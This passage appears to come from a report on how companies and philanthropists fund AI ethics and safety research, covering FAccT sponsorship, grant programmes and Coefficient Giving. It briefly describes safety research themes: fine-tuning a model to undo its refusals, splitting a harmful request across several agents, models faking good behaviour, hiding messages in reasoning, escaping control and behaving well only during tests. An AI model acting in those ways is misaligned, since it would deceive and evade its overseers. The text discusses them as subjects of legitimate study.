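
FAccT has adopted some of this advice. Its current policy disclaims any endorsement of sponsors, and the organisers share the budget at the town hall and on the conference's message board. But the policy sets no limit on one sponsor's share. It also makes sponsors difficult to reject, because at least two members must object before there is a vote, and a majority must then vote against the sponsor. Barocas and Hildebrandt opposed detailed criteria for rejecting sponsors, partly because any company that met them could claim FAccT's approval. This is a fair concern, but without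 such criteria, decisions can be swayed by the most recent scandal, as the review acknowledged.

Dudy and colleagues tested how widely attendees shared the view that had won the standing ovation. In the summer of 2025, 128 people voted online on statements about the conference, most of them written by other participants. Only 34% agreed that FAccT should refuse sponsorship from big corporations, while 43% disagreed. Taking only the minimum industry money needed to operate had more support, with 38% in favor and 28% against. The clearest majority, 72%, opposed reducing sponsorship by ending financial support for attendees.

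The voters were volunteers, their number was about 6.5% of the membership of FAccT's main online channel, and people could vote twice. The poll is still better evidence than applause, which shows only the views of those who clap. It suggests that many attendees dislike company money but dislike the likely alternative more. The researchers faced a similar problem, since Google provided free computing for their study.

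Some attendees object to sponsors because of who their customers are. A researcher interviewed on the podcast Computer Says Maybe had asked at a FAccT town hall why the conference took money from military contractors. General rules about independence don't address this objection, because attendees may not want to be associated with a sponsor even if it doesn't interfere with the programme.

### The Partnership on AI

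Companies also paid for a permanent forum, the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study AI's effects on society and agree on good practice. It soon recruited universities and campaign groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). From 2017, half its board members came from companies and half from other organisations.

Giving campaign groups equal seats on the board made the partnership more balanced on paper than Google's council, but it did not give them equal power over what the companies did. The companies provided most of the money and were the ones that had to change their behaviour, and the partnership could publish recommendations but couldn't make members follow them.

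Access Now, a human rights organisation, left the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2020. It said it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", nor that PAI had encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on face recognition and similar technologies that allow mass surveillance, which PAI was very unlikely to support because its members sold such technology.

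The objection about results is the more serious one, because the partnership's purpose was to improve what companies do. It is also hard for outsiders to prove or disprove. A company that adopts a recommendation may have already planned the change, and a campaign group might not hear about a product that a company quietly dropped. Access Now could judge better than most outsiders, but it could report only on its own dealings with the companies.

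When Access Now left the Partnership on AI, it lost a regular place at meetings with the largest AI companies. Its departure gave critics a credible source with inside experience, but the partnership continued, and other campaign groups still work with it. In 2025 the partnership held a networking event at FAccT with Coworker.org, which supports employees who organise at work, and the research institute Data & Society, according to its *Participatory Engagement for AI Mixer at FAccT 2025* (2025).

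### Rodrigo Ochigame's account

The strongest accusation came from Rodrigo Ochigame, a former AI ethics researcher at the MIT Media Lab, in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, which The Intercept published in December 2019. Ochigame had worked under the lab's director, Joichi Ito, and left in August 2019 after Ito apologised for his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

The Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center were the main recipients of a $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance. Its donors included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, which the founder of eBay created. Ochigame argued that much of the resulting talk about ethics helped technology companies campaign against strict laws. He distinguished three policies: voluntary principles, moderate rules that require technical adjustments, and laws that restrict or ban a technology. He argued that companies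 could accept the first two, and that well-funded ethics research mostly supported those two policies.

Ochigame's main example was a draft report by the Partnership on AI on software that predicts whether defendants will commit crimes. California was considering wider use of such software. He and some colleagues thought the draft treated the software's faults as technical problems that better data could fix, when the state could decide not to use it. The Media Lab belonged to the partnership, and he quotes the complaint that neither the ACLU, MIT "nor any other nonprofit has any power in this partnership". Abdalla and Abdalla repeat the quotation in their criticism of the partnership, so their paper and Ochigame's article should not count as independent reports.

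Ochigame saw drafts and messages that outsiders did not, so his account is good evidence about one laboratory and one report, but it does not establish that companies invented the field. The workshops that became FAccT started in 2014, before the $27 million fund existed, and some of the field's best-known papers embarrassed its sponsors. The fund's donors were foundations and individuals, whose interests may differ from those of the companies their wealth came from.

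Elettra Bietti, then at Harvard, thought that critics of ethics washing were going too far. At FAccT's January 2020 meeting, she argued that companies had misused the language of ethics, but that it was also a mistake to dismiss moral philosophy for this reason. She called this dismissal "ethics bashing". Her argument does not answer much of Ochigame's complaint, which was mainly that money and lobbying had narrowed the debate. Abdalla and Abdalla were more cautious than Ochigame about motives. They noted that the tobacco companies' intentions became known only through lawsuits, and said they could not prove that technology companies meant to influence universities.

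### Sponsorship across computer science

Company sponsorship extends well beyond FAccT. Abdalla and Abdalla found that at least two of the 14 companies on their list of Big Tech firms sponsored NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, at the highest level every year from 2015. In the most recent years they examined, more than five did.

All but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had at least one organiser who worked for a Big Tech company or had done so recently. The exception was a 2018 workshop on AI in finance, whose organisers included the heads of AI at four big banks. Facebook was the only sponsor of another workshop, on responsible and reproducible AI.

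The workshop figure shows that company researchers were nearly always present, but not that they were in charge, because a workshop counted if even one organiser had a company tie. Suppose a quarter of potential organisers have such a tie, the same share as on FAccT's steering committee, and six are picked at random for each workshop. The chance that none of the six has a tie is 0.75⁶, or about 18%. About 82% of workshops would therefore have at least one organiser with a tie, even if companies made no effort to get involved.

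The broadest evidence comes from *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, a study by Yongzhen Wang published in July 2026. It covers 172 highly ranked conferences, which met 2,670 times between 2000 and 2024. Wang identified sponsors by hand from websites and printed proceedings, leaving out non-profit organisations and companies that only rented exhibition space. He counted 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies.

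Of the 172 conferences, 168 had a corporate sponsor at some point. The share with sponsors rose from under 50% to over 70% between 2005 and 2009, and the number of different sponsors almost doubled between 2015 and 2019. Sponsorship then fell moderately, perhaps because the pandemic moved many conferences online. Fewer than 20% of the companies accounted for 80% of the sponsorships.

Growth in sponsorship varied widely by field. Machine learning and computer vision conferences gained many sponsors between 2015 and 2024, and one computer vision conference had more than 100 in 2017. In the theory of computation, the number of sponsors per conference did not grow significantly over the whole period.

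Wang also used the data to rank conferences, linking each company to the conferences it sponsors and giving more weight to frequent sponsorship. A conference scores highly if high-scoring companies sponsor it, and a company scores highly if it sponsors high-scoring conferences. A computer recalculates the scores until they settle, much as Google's original search method did to rank web pages by the links between them. The ranking measures which conferences attract companies' attention, and it differs from academic rankings because companies and academics value different fields.

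These figures show that companies sponsor subjects they find useful, but not that sponsorship led researchers to take up those subjects, since machine learning was attracting students, grants and customers at the same time. The study also counts sponsorships regardless of value, so a $2,000 contribution counts the same as one of $75,000.

### Influence over speakers and topics

The evidence that sponsors affect who speaks at FAccT, or what they speak about, is mostly indirect. One of the four keynote speakers in 2025, Kristian Lum, worked for a sponsor, Google DeepMind. But Lum had been a prominent researcher on fairness in criminal justice long before joining the company, and would have been a natural choice anyway.

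Company employees also help run the review process. FAccT's 2026 list of 125 area chairs, who oversee paper reviews, includes eight people who worked for Google, four for Microsoft, one for Meta and one for Sony, together 11% of the total. The list also includes Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed, and P. M. Krafft, one of the conference's harshest critics.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argued in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, which appeared at FAccT itself, that companies take part in the conference to certify their commitment to ethics. In their view, this pushes the field towards studying faults in data and models and away from the people AI harms. They wanted stricter conflict-of-interest rules and more room for activists.

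Their main example was a 2021 FAccT paper that audited software from Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants. Pymetrics paid the university team, agreed with the team on a limited set of questions, and employed four of the eight authors, including its chief executive. In return, the researchers could examine source code that outsiders rarely see. Readers had good reason to ask which questions the agreement left out, though the paper may well be accurate. Dropping every conference sponsor would not have solved this problem, because Pymetrics funded the research directly.

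FAccT published Young and colleagues' paper in a year when Amazon, DeepMind and Microsoft were all sponsors. It also published *Stochastic Parrots*, so it is hard to believe that sponsors keep criticism out of the programme. These papers are weaker evidence against milder effects, such as a researcher avoiding a topic because a possible employer is in the audience. One participant in the 2025 poll described the industry's influence on FAccT, including who ran workshops, as "noticeable & sometimes problematic". Half of those who voted on that statement passed rather than agreeing or disagreeing, which suggests that many regular attendees could not judge the industry's influence.

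Comparing FAccT's programme before, during and after Google's absence as a sponsor would mostly measure the effect of removing a logo and some free registrations, because Google's employees stayed involved. Madeleine Clare Elish, for example, was on the conference's executive committee in 2023, a year after the vote to reject the company.

Sponsorship has clearly changed who speaks at conferences by driving some critics away, which no sponsor intended. In 2018 researchers from Cardiff and Amsterdam withdrew from the Amsterdam Privacy Conference because its sponsors included Palantir, a data analysis company with a contract from the US immigration enforcement agency. FAccT has had no obvious loss of this kind. It received a record 985 papers for its 2026 conference, 21% more than the year before (FAccT, 2026), but that total doesn't show how many critics of its sponsors sent their work elsewhere.

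## Grants from AI laboratories for outside safety research, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the laboratories that build the leading AI models have supported outside research on the risks of those models with grants, fellowships and free computing. This helps the laboratories because their own staff can try only some of the ideas for making the next model safe, and because governments are more likely to trust outside results than a company's report on itself. These aims can conflict, since a laboratory may want outsiders to find faults it can fix but also want reassuring results.

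### The first two funds

In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, offered $10 million for research on how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* ranged from $100,000 to $2 million and were open to university laboratories, non-profits and individuals. Graduate students could win a $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline.

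The topics came from a weakness in OpenAI's own training methods. OpenAI had people judge its models' behaviour and trained the models on those judgements, which would no longer work if a model wrote a million lines of code that nobody could check. It was therefore particularly interested in three kinds of research:

- Weak-to-strong generalisation asks whether a powerful model with a weaker supervisor learns what the supervisor intended or copies its mistakes.
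- Interpretability looks inside a model, perhaps to build a lie detector for AI.
- Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems.

The grants were part of OpenAI's Superalignment project. OpenAI disbanded the project's team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, but the grants continued. University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) reports an award that November and gives an acceptance rate below 2%. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute funded about one applicant in eight in 2015. The applicants OpenAI rejected had still planned projects for its call. Some may have done the work anyway, in which case the call influenced more research than it paid for.

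The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023, a week before the first international summit on AI safety. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those companies, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn, who had also paid for the Puerto Rico conference, together contributed more than $10 million. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* listed the fund's main topics as tests for dangerous capabilities and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The Forum says a later call, which closed in January 2025, concentrated on cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents.

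At first the companies kept some distance from the awards. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, administered the fund with advice from outside experts, and Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* stressed the fund's independence. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named a second group that December, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The Forum reserves the remaining money for "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent obstacles to safety research, according to its *AI Safety Fund*.

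The separation between the companies and the awards depended on one intermediary, and when it closed, the companies' own association, the Forum, took its place. Nothing suggests that the Forum has chosen grantees to please its members. The NSF's exclusion of Amazon was more secure because the agency had its own review system and would continue to exist even if the programme ended.

### Six later programmes

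The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. Its early backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which supplied computing power, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in early 2026.

The other five programmes all date from 2026. In June, Google DeepMind and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on safety among many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). In August, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, offered free use of Tinker, its service for training models further on new examples (Thinking Machines Lab, *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

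OpenAI announced the remaining three:

- In August it named 14 policy projects, in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).
- In September it invited proposals on teenagers, in OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026).
- In November it pledged money to an international research network on children, in OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*.

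| Programme | Who set the topics | Who chooses grantees | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute | The institute, with an expert advisory board | Unclear | Grants of up to £1 million, plus computing from Amazon and Anthropic |
| Safety among many agents | The funders, drawing on three of their own papers | The funders jointly | No general rule; each funder may add terms | Cash, up to $1 million per project |
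| Tinker credits | Thinking Machines Lab, which also accepts other topics | Probably the company | Unclear | Up to $50,000 of its own product |
| Policy grants | Applicants, starting from OpenAI's policy paper | OpenAI | OpenAI wants outputs that add to public understanding; no stated veto | $1 million in cash and up to $1 million of its own product, across 14 projects |
| Teenagers and AI | OpenAI | OpenAI's panel of "internal experts and advisors" | Encouraged but not required; OpenAI must get a report | Cash, up to $1 million per project |
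| Children and AI | An international charter; OpenAI's share is for measurement tools | Unclear | Teams control their conclusions; negative results also come out | $2 million; form not stated |

OpenAI also has smaller programmes. Its *Advancing youth safety in EMEA* describes support for organisations in and around Europe, including support for an Italian charity's mental health chatbot for teenagers. PulseAugur's *OpenAI launches safety fellowship and strengthens child protection measures* reports that a fellowship running from September 2026 to February 2027 gives outside safety researchers a stipend, computing and mentors.

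### Who decides what to study

The Alignment Project puts a public body, the UK AI Security Institute, between the laboratories and the researchers. The institute announced the first 60 awards when it welcomed OpenAI and Microsoft, so neither company could have set the topics of that round in return for its money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, or about 21%, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. That share is close to the 20% limit that Barocas and Hildebrandt recommended for any one sponsor of FAccT. The project could continue at nearly the same size without OpenAI.

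The separation is incomplete because Zico Kolter, one of the project's advisers, sits on OpenAI's board. He was already an adviser in July 2025, months before OpenAI gave any money, so its funding did not get him the position. He would still have a conflict of interest over a proposal to test OpenAI's models. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* names three other advisers, Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, so he would not be the only person advising on it.

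The companies also have little to fight over. A model that ignores instructions is hard to sell, and the British government doesn't want one in use either. OpenAI's Mia Glaese said that the project complemented the company's own alignment work and that independent teams should test different assumptions. Dietterich's argument that there is nothing to control where everyone already agrees applies well here. Disagreement would come over questions outside alignment, such as whether a laboratory should build a particular model at all, which a fund for alignment research doesn't have to answer.

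OpenAI had much more influence over the policy grants. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out the company's own ideas for sharing the benefits of AI, and *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) required every applicant to name which of those ideas their project would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". Opponents of OpenAI's proposals could therefore apply, but an economist with a different proposal first had to connect it to one of OpenAI's.

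Semafor noted that the 14 winners span the political spectrum, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute to the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute. Nine projects are about the economy and access to AI, and five are about what OpenAI calls resilience. The Tax Foundation will study how to raise revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits. The Progressive Policy Institute will design insurance that pays out when a whole occupation declines. The Institute for Security and Technology will work on how companies and governments could recognise an AI system that is improving itself out of control, and who should then respond.

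Some of the work is close to OpenAI's commercial interests. The Abundance Institute will compare ways for US states to generate and transmit more electricity for data centres while benefiting local people. OpenAI needs data centres and includes infrastructure and energy among its policy priorities (OpenAI, 2026). None of the 14 project summaries is about making AI companies legally liable for harm, but OpenAI did not publish the losing proposals, so this doesn't show that it turned such projects down.

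The grants are probably too small to redirect any of these organisations. They average about $71,000 in cash for six months of work, which might pay for one researcher at a think tank. OpenAI's main gain is that 14 outside institutions will treat its paper as a starting point for debate, even if they end up disagreeing with it.

Competition for the money is hard to judge. OpenAI reported that more than 400 people and organisations had responded to its call. If all of them applied for grants, the success rate was about 3.5%. But OpenAI had already counted more than 400 responses by 9 June, almost three weeks before applications closed, so the total may include people who only sent comments.

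OpenAI's teenagers programme funds research on how AI affects the friendships, self-esteem and emotional development of people aged 13 to 17. Most of the technical grants pay for studies of models in the laboratory before release, while this programme pays for studies of their effects once people use them. OpenAI may give preference to studies of ChatGPT, and a study of whether the funder's own product does harm is close to what would have been convincing evidence of independence in Munich.

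Two of OpenAI's selection criteria can conflict. Reviewers are to favour projects that would produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings suit AI companies, and to consider how well a project "complements OpenAI's internal research agenda". If OpenAI has already studied whether ChatGPT makes teenagers lonelier, an outside team proposing to repeat the study may score badly for adding little, even though repeating it would be the best way to check OpenAI's answer. Applicants may also not know what the internal agenda contains, and a panel chosen by OpenAI decides how much fit with that agenda counts.

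### What researchers may publish

OpenAI encourages recipients of its grants for research on teenagers to publish their findings, but does not require it. They must send OpenAI an update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report. OpenAI could therefore learn that ChatGPT harms some teenagers without the public finding out, even if it never asks a researcher to keep quiet.

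Most academics want to publish, so this may rarely happen. Studies that find no clear effect are at greater risk, because journals are less keen to publish them and authors are less keen to write them up. If those studies go unpublished, the published research will be misleading, and the bias could run in either direction. Winners may also have to sign a grant agreement with further conditions, which OpenAI's call does not set out.

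The $2 million for children's research comes with better protection for the researchers' independence. The money goes to a scientific network under a coalition that UNICEF, France, Spain and other partners launched in July 2026 (UNICEF, *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI signed the coalition's charter at the Paris Peace Forum. Under the charter, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and findings will be made public even if they are negative or inconclusive.

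OpenAI accepted those terms only two months after leaving publication optional in its own programme. A laboratory will evidently agree to stronger rules when somebody else writes them and it signs publicly. OpenAI could easily adopt the same rule for teenagers, perhaps with an exception for data that could identify a child.

Even under the charter, OpenAI has some influence over what is studied, because its money pays for shared tools to measure the risks and opportunities of AI for children. The choice of measure affects what later studies can find. If researchers agree to measure hours of use, for example, they may miss a child who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes a day about something the child should be telling a parent. OpenAI doesn't appear to control the design of the tools, so it is worth looking closely at who does.

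The pledge also has an obvious political use. In the same announcement, OpenAI states its support for legislation on young people's safety and says it looks forward to working with European policymakers on the EU Kids Act. Facebook had mentioned its Munich partnership in a similar setting. The OpenAI pledge will be more useful to legislators if the network publishes as promised, because they can then check the company's arguments against the results.

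### The June 2026 call on groups of agents

The June 2026 call is the clearest case of funders deliberately steering research. Google DeepMind, its parent company's charity Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the Cooperative AI Foundation openly wanted researchers to focus less exclusively on single models and more on groups of them.

One company now usually runs all the agents working on a task, but the funders expect millions of agents from different organisations to negotiate and trade with one another soon. Heaven reports in *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact* that Rohin Shah, who directs the company's research on the safety of highly capable AI, thinks agents that take instructions from other agents create a new class of risk.

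Testing each agent separately can miss risks that arise from several agents together. If every available agent refuses to tell a criminal how to break into a bank's computers, the criminal could split the job into ten harmless-looking questions and send each to a different agent. All ten agents would pass their safety tests, and the criminal would still get the instructions. Groups of agents could also cause harm without anyone misusing them. Trading agents that each react sensibly to a falling price could together cause a crash, and pricing agents could learn to keep prices high without being told to.

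In Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders asked for four kinds of work:

- **Test environments** in which large numbers of realistic agents can interact safely.
- **The science of agent networks**, including how groups acquire abilities or goals that no member has.
- **Agent infrastructure**, such as ways to check an agent's identity and reputation.
- **Oversight**, including ways to detect collusion and trace a failure to the agents that caused it.

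The funders particularly emphasized the test environments, because researchers can't compare results in the other areas without them. They also published an unusually detailed list of what they would not fund. It rules out alignment and interpretability work on single agents, tools that help people cooperate, purely philosophical or policy research, and work on who gets to use powerful agents and how far that concentrates power.

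The funders named three papers that had inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, so three of the five funders had already argued for the research in print. They also credited earlier work, some of it from the 1980s and 1990s, including papers co-written by Michael Wooldridge and Vincent Conitzer, two of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grantees. The funders chose to expand this existing field and decided which parts of it should grow fastest.

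### When open steering helps a field

A funder can help a field by paying for something that everyone needs but nobody has enough reason to build. A good test environment for thousands of agents might take several engineers two years to build, and their team would get one paper from it while other teams used it to write dozens. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* calls such basic advances a global public good, which is the usual economic argument for philanthropy or public money. Reviewers for the June call also had to apply this reasoning to individual proposals by asking why commercial interests would not solve the problem.

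It also helped that the funders were open about which topics they excluded. Researchers on those topics knew not to waste a month on a proposal, and critics could see what the funders had left out. Outsiders had no such chance with the Munich gift letter, and in the NSF programme they had to infer the exclusions from requirements such as "computational innovation".

Openness is not enough if nobody else pays for the excluded work. Single-agent safety has other funders, including the Alignment Project. The funders called power concentration a distinct agenda but did not name anyone who would support it. Dietterich thought universities should study this kind of question as a counterweight to industry. Leaving it out is reasonable, since a programme partly funded by Google would be a poor choice to decide which research on Google's power deserves money. But a funder without Google's interests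 then needs to support that research, and $10 million for one subject makes the gap easier to overlook.

Google also gains from the way the call treats agent infrastructure. The funders gave A2A, which Google created, as an example of the new protocols that let agents communicate, and warned that such protocols tend to put usefulness ahead of security. Inviting researchers to attack A2A is to Google's credit. However, the funders wanted work that tests and strengthens existing infrastructure, and considered attempts to replace it less practical. They may be right, because people rarely abandon a standard that everyone else uses, but this position also suits the owner of an established standard.

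The call includes a request for tools that would trace failures to particular agents, and Google DeepMind still funds and does research on single models. Both facts count against the suspicion, which a harsher critic might hold, that the company funds research on interacting agents to draw attention away from its own responsibility for harm. A critic might suspect this because it is harder to blame any one company when many companies' agents cause harm by interacting than when a single model misbehaves.

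The choice of grantees is less reassuring than the choice of topics. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders consider applications together, and whichever funder pays for a project may add its own conditions. Schmidt Sciences runs the process, but no rule keeps Google DeepMind from seeing or judging proposals, whereas the NSF's rules kept Amazon from doing so. A proposal to expose weaknesses in Google's agents would therefore go to a group that includes Google DeepMind. The other four funders could defend it, but one of them, Google.org, is also part of Google, and the fortune behind Schmidt Sciences came from Google.

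Schmidt Sciences' payment terms also partly resemble those of the Munich gift. It pays for long projects one year at a time, and later payments depend on progress "among other factors". A researcher who meets the agreed goals has a stronger claim to the next payment than the Munich institute had, but still no guarantee.

The June call seems to steer research usefully. The research gap is real, the funders explained their reasons, and the most valuable product would be test environments that their critics could also use. The programme would be easier to trust if the two Google organisations took no part in selecting projects. $10 million would pay for between 10 and 33 larger projects at $300,000 to $1 million each, which could be enough to set the direction of a young field for several years.

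### Dependence on company models and data

Under the June call, applicants could not rely on simple simulations or classical game theory unless they had a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. The funders wanted research on frontier models, the most capable available, with the models using tools and memory as they would in practice. This makes the results more relevant, but researchers generally have to buy access to these models from a laboratory. If a $300,000 project spends $60,000 on running commercial models, a fifth of the grant goes back to the industry, possibly to one of the funders.

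Some laboratories pay grants in credits for their own products. Credits cost a company less than their face value if it charges customers more than it spends on computing. For example, if Thinking Machines spends 60 cents to provide a dollar's worth of Tinker, a $50,000 award costs it $30,000. The researcher also learns to use the company's product and may become a customer.

Grantees can't pay salaries with credits, so the awards are most useful to groups that already have money for staff, which tend to be the well-known ones. The value of the credits will also vary widely among OpenAI's policy grantees, depending on how much their projects use AI. Nanyang Technological University plans to simulate how households respond to government payments using AI agents, which could take a lot of credits, while the Tax Foundation's white paper probably won't need many.

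Access to a tool such as Tinker can make research possible that money alone could not. Suppose a model refuses every request for help with a biological weapon. Someone testing it through a chat window can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. With Tinker, a researcher can train the model on examples in which it answers difficult questions instead of refusing them, and then ask again. If it now gives useful answers, it already had the knowledge, and anyone who downloads the model could extract it the same way. Thinking Machines Lab asks for such tests, and for safeguards that survive this kind of training.

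Thinking Machines had recently released two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The company's grant topics therefore concern risks that its own releases help create. It largely takes open release for granted and seeks research on making it safer, though work on the worst a released model could do might show that some models should stay closed. It also welcomes proof that lasting safeguards are impossible, which would be awkward for the company. Researchers who download the weights can continue their work if Thinking Machines later loses interest, at least if they can pay for the computing themselves.

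Limited access to AI models has narrowed the UK AI Security Institute's research. The institute had tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by July 2025, but without direct access to their weights or training data, according to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*. Its staff could measure a model's responses to prompts, but could not examine the calculations behind them or check whether the model had seen the test questions in training. This would make it harder to detect a model that recognised a safety test and behaved well only during it.

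The laboratories have good reason to guard their weights, because anyone who stole them could remove every safeguard. Training data may also contain trade secrets or personal information. Even the institute, with its government backing and specialist staff, had access only because the laboratories agreed to it. A university group with a $300,000 grant would have much less bargaining power, so it is likely to choose questions it can answer from a model's outputs.

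Data about users is even scarcer. OpenAI prefers proposals that study teenagers' use of ChatGPT, but its call doesn't offer access to their conversations. Researchers have to explain how they will recruit participants and protect their privacy. Surveys and experiments with volunteers can reveal a lot, and sharing teenagers' private conversations would be hard to justify without strict safeguards. But the teenagers most at risk may be the least likely to volunteer. OpenAI can look for signs of harm among all its users, while the researchers it funds see only those who agree to take part. Protected databases, which Yochai Benkler proposed in 2019 when discussing the NSF programme, would address this better than a larger grant.

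## Coefficient Giving and the fortunes behind safety research

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, spent $157 million on technical AI safety research that year. That was more than 20 times what the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015. Unlike the laboratories that fund outside research, Coefficient Giving sells no AI models, so it has no product to protect. However, its main donors invested early in Anthropic, and many of its likely future donors own shares in it.

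### One couple's fortune

Coefficient Giving became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its main funder, Good Ventures, is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion given away so far.

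Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The couple therefore supplied roughly four-fifths of the total. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the other donors gave mostly to global health, so the couple's share of the AI money is probably higher.

Technical AI safety received only about 15% of Coefficient Giving's 2025 total. The organisation's largest grant ever went towards a $276 million purchase of malaria nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which it paid $212 million and GiveWell paid the rest (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Even a minor part of its budget can be a very large share of the funding for a small research field.

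Open Philanthropy entered that field in 2015 by adding $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's grants. It then spent heavily on training. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that prepares people for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme now takes around 100 at a time. It admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some alumni work at the largest AI companies and at government institutes.

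Spending on technical research rose much later, more than tripling from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it funded over 200 grants. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, explained in his letter that better AI models had made safety experiments easier, so the field now lacked money and people more than promising ideas. The spending figures exclude research on AI governance, which Coefficient Giving also funds.

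### The 2025 call for proposals

Much of the increase came through a single call for proposals. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Its staff drew up the list of topics with technical advisers. The table lists all 21 topics, grouped as in the call but in simpler words.

| Group | Topics |
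|---|---|
| Attacks and safeguards | Getting around a model's safeguards; keeping control of a model that tries to escape it; hidden triggers and other stress tests; alternatives to training on attacks; removing dangerous knowledge for good |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Models that fake good behaviour in training; hidden messages in a model's written reasoning; the "psychology" of models; whether models can conceal dangerous behaviour; models that deceive their human judges |
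| Looking inside models | Practical uses of interpretability; monitoring a model's internal signals; finding the concepts it uses; small models for study; making it reason in the open; benchmarks for interpretability; more transparent designs |
| Theory | Estimating very rare misbehaviour from a model's inner workings; which solutions training tends to favour |
| Other approaches | Clearer thinking about the risks of powerful AI; ambitious new ideas for aligning superintelligence |

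None of the 21 topics is about discrimination, privacy, employment or the power of AI companies. The omission is less surprising here than in the NSF's programme on fairness, because Open Philanthropy asked only for technical safety research.

The call also overlapped with research the laboratories were funding. OpenAI's 2023 grants had covered interpretability and the supervision of powerful models, and the call covered both in more detail. Some of its topics, particularly whether a model can conceal dangerous behaviour, could produce awkward results for a laboratory, but a laboratory would also want to know about such problems, ideally before its customers found them.

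Applying was unusually easy. Researchers started with a 300-word expression of interest and needed no previous experience in safety research. They could ask for anything from a small amount of computing to the cost of founding an organisation. The call probably brought a wider range of people into the field while concentrating them on 21 subjects.

Berger is aware of this problem. In his letter he warned against the "strategic funder" who has a plan and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. He preferred to stay open to good proposals, because researchers often know more about a problem than a funder does. But he also wanted staff to take charge of big problems and help create organisations that could absorb more money. Coefficient Giving takes this second approach with *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of "ambitious AI safety initiatives" that had opened by September 2026.

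### Resolution and Redwood

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, a new research group formerly called Sequent. The grant exceeded Coefficient Giving's total spending on technical AI safety in 2025, though Resolution may spend it over several years. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well the group hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up mathematical theory about alignment, together with experiments. It will pay well above the usual rates for academics and non-profits and pass on a small part of the base to other researchers.

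Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Barocas and Hildebrandt thought no sponsor of FAccT should have more than a 20% share. But the published conditions on Resolution's grant are better than those reported for Facebook's gift in Munich, which let Facebook withhold a payment without a reason. A third of Resolution's money depends on recruitment and computing, not on whether its results are welcome.

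The only other protection is Coefficient Giving's judgement about whether to renew the grant. Resolution hopes to find a mix of funders later, and mentions new money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing. If it succeeds, it will depend less on one couple and more on the value of the companies it wants to keep up with.

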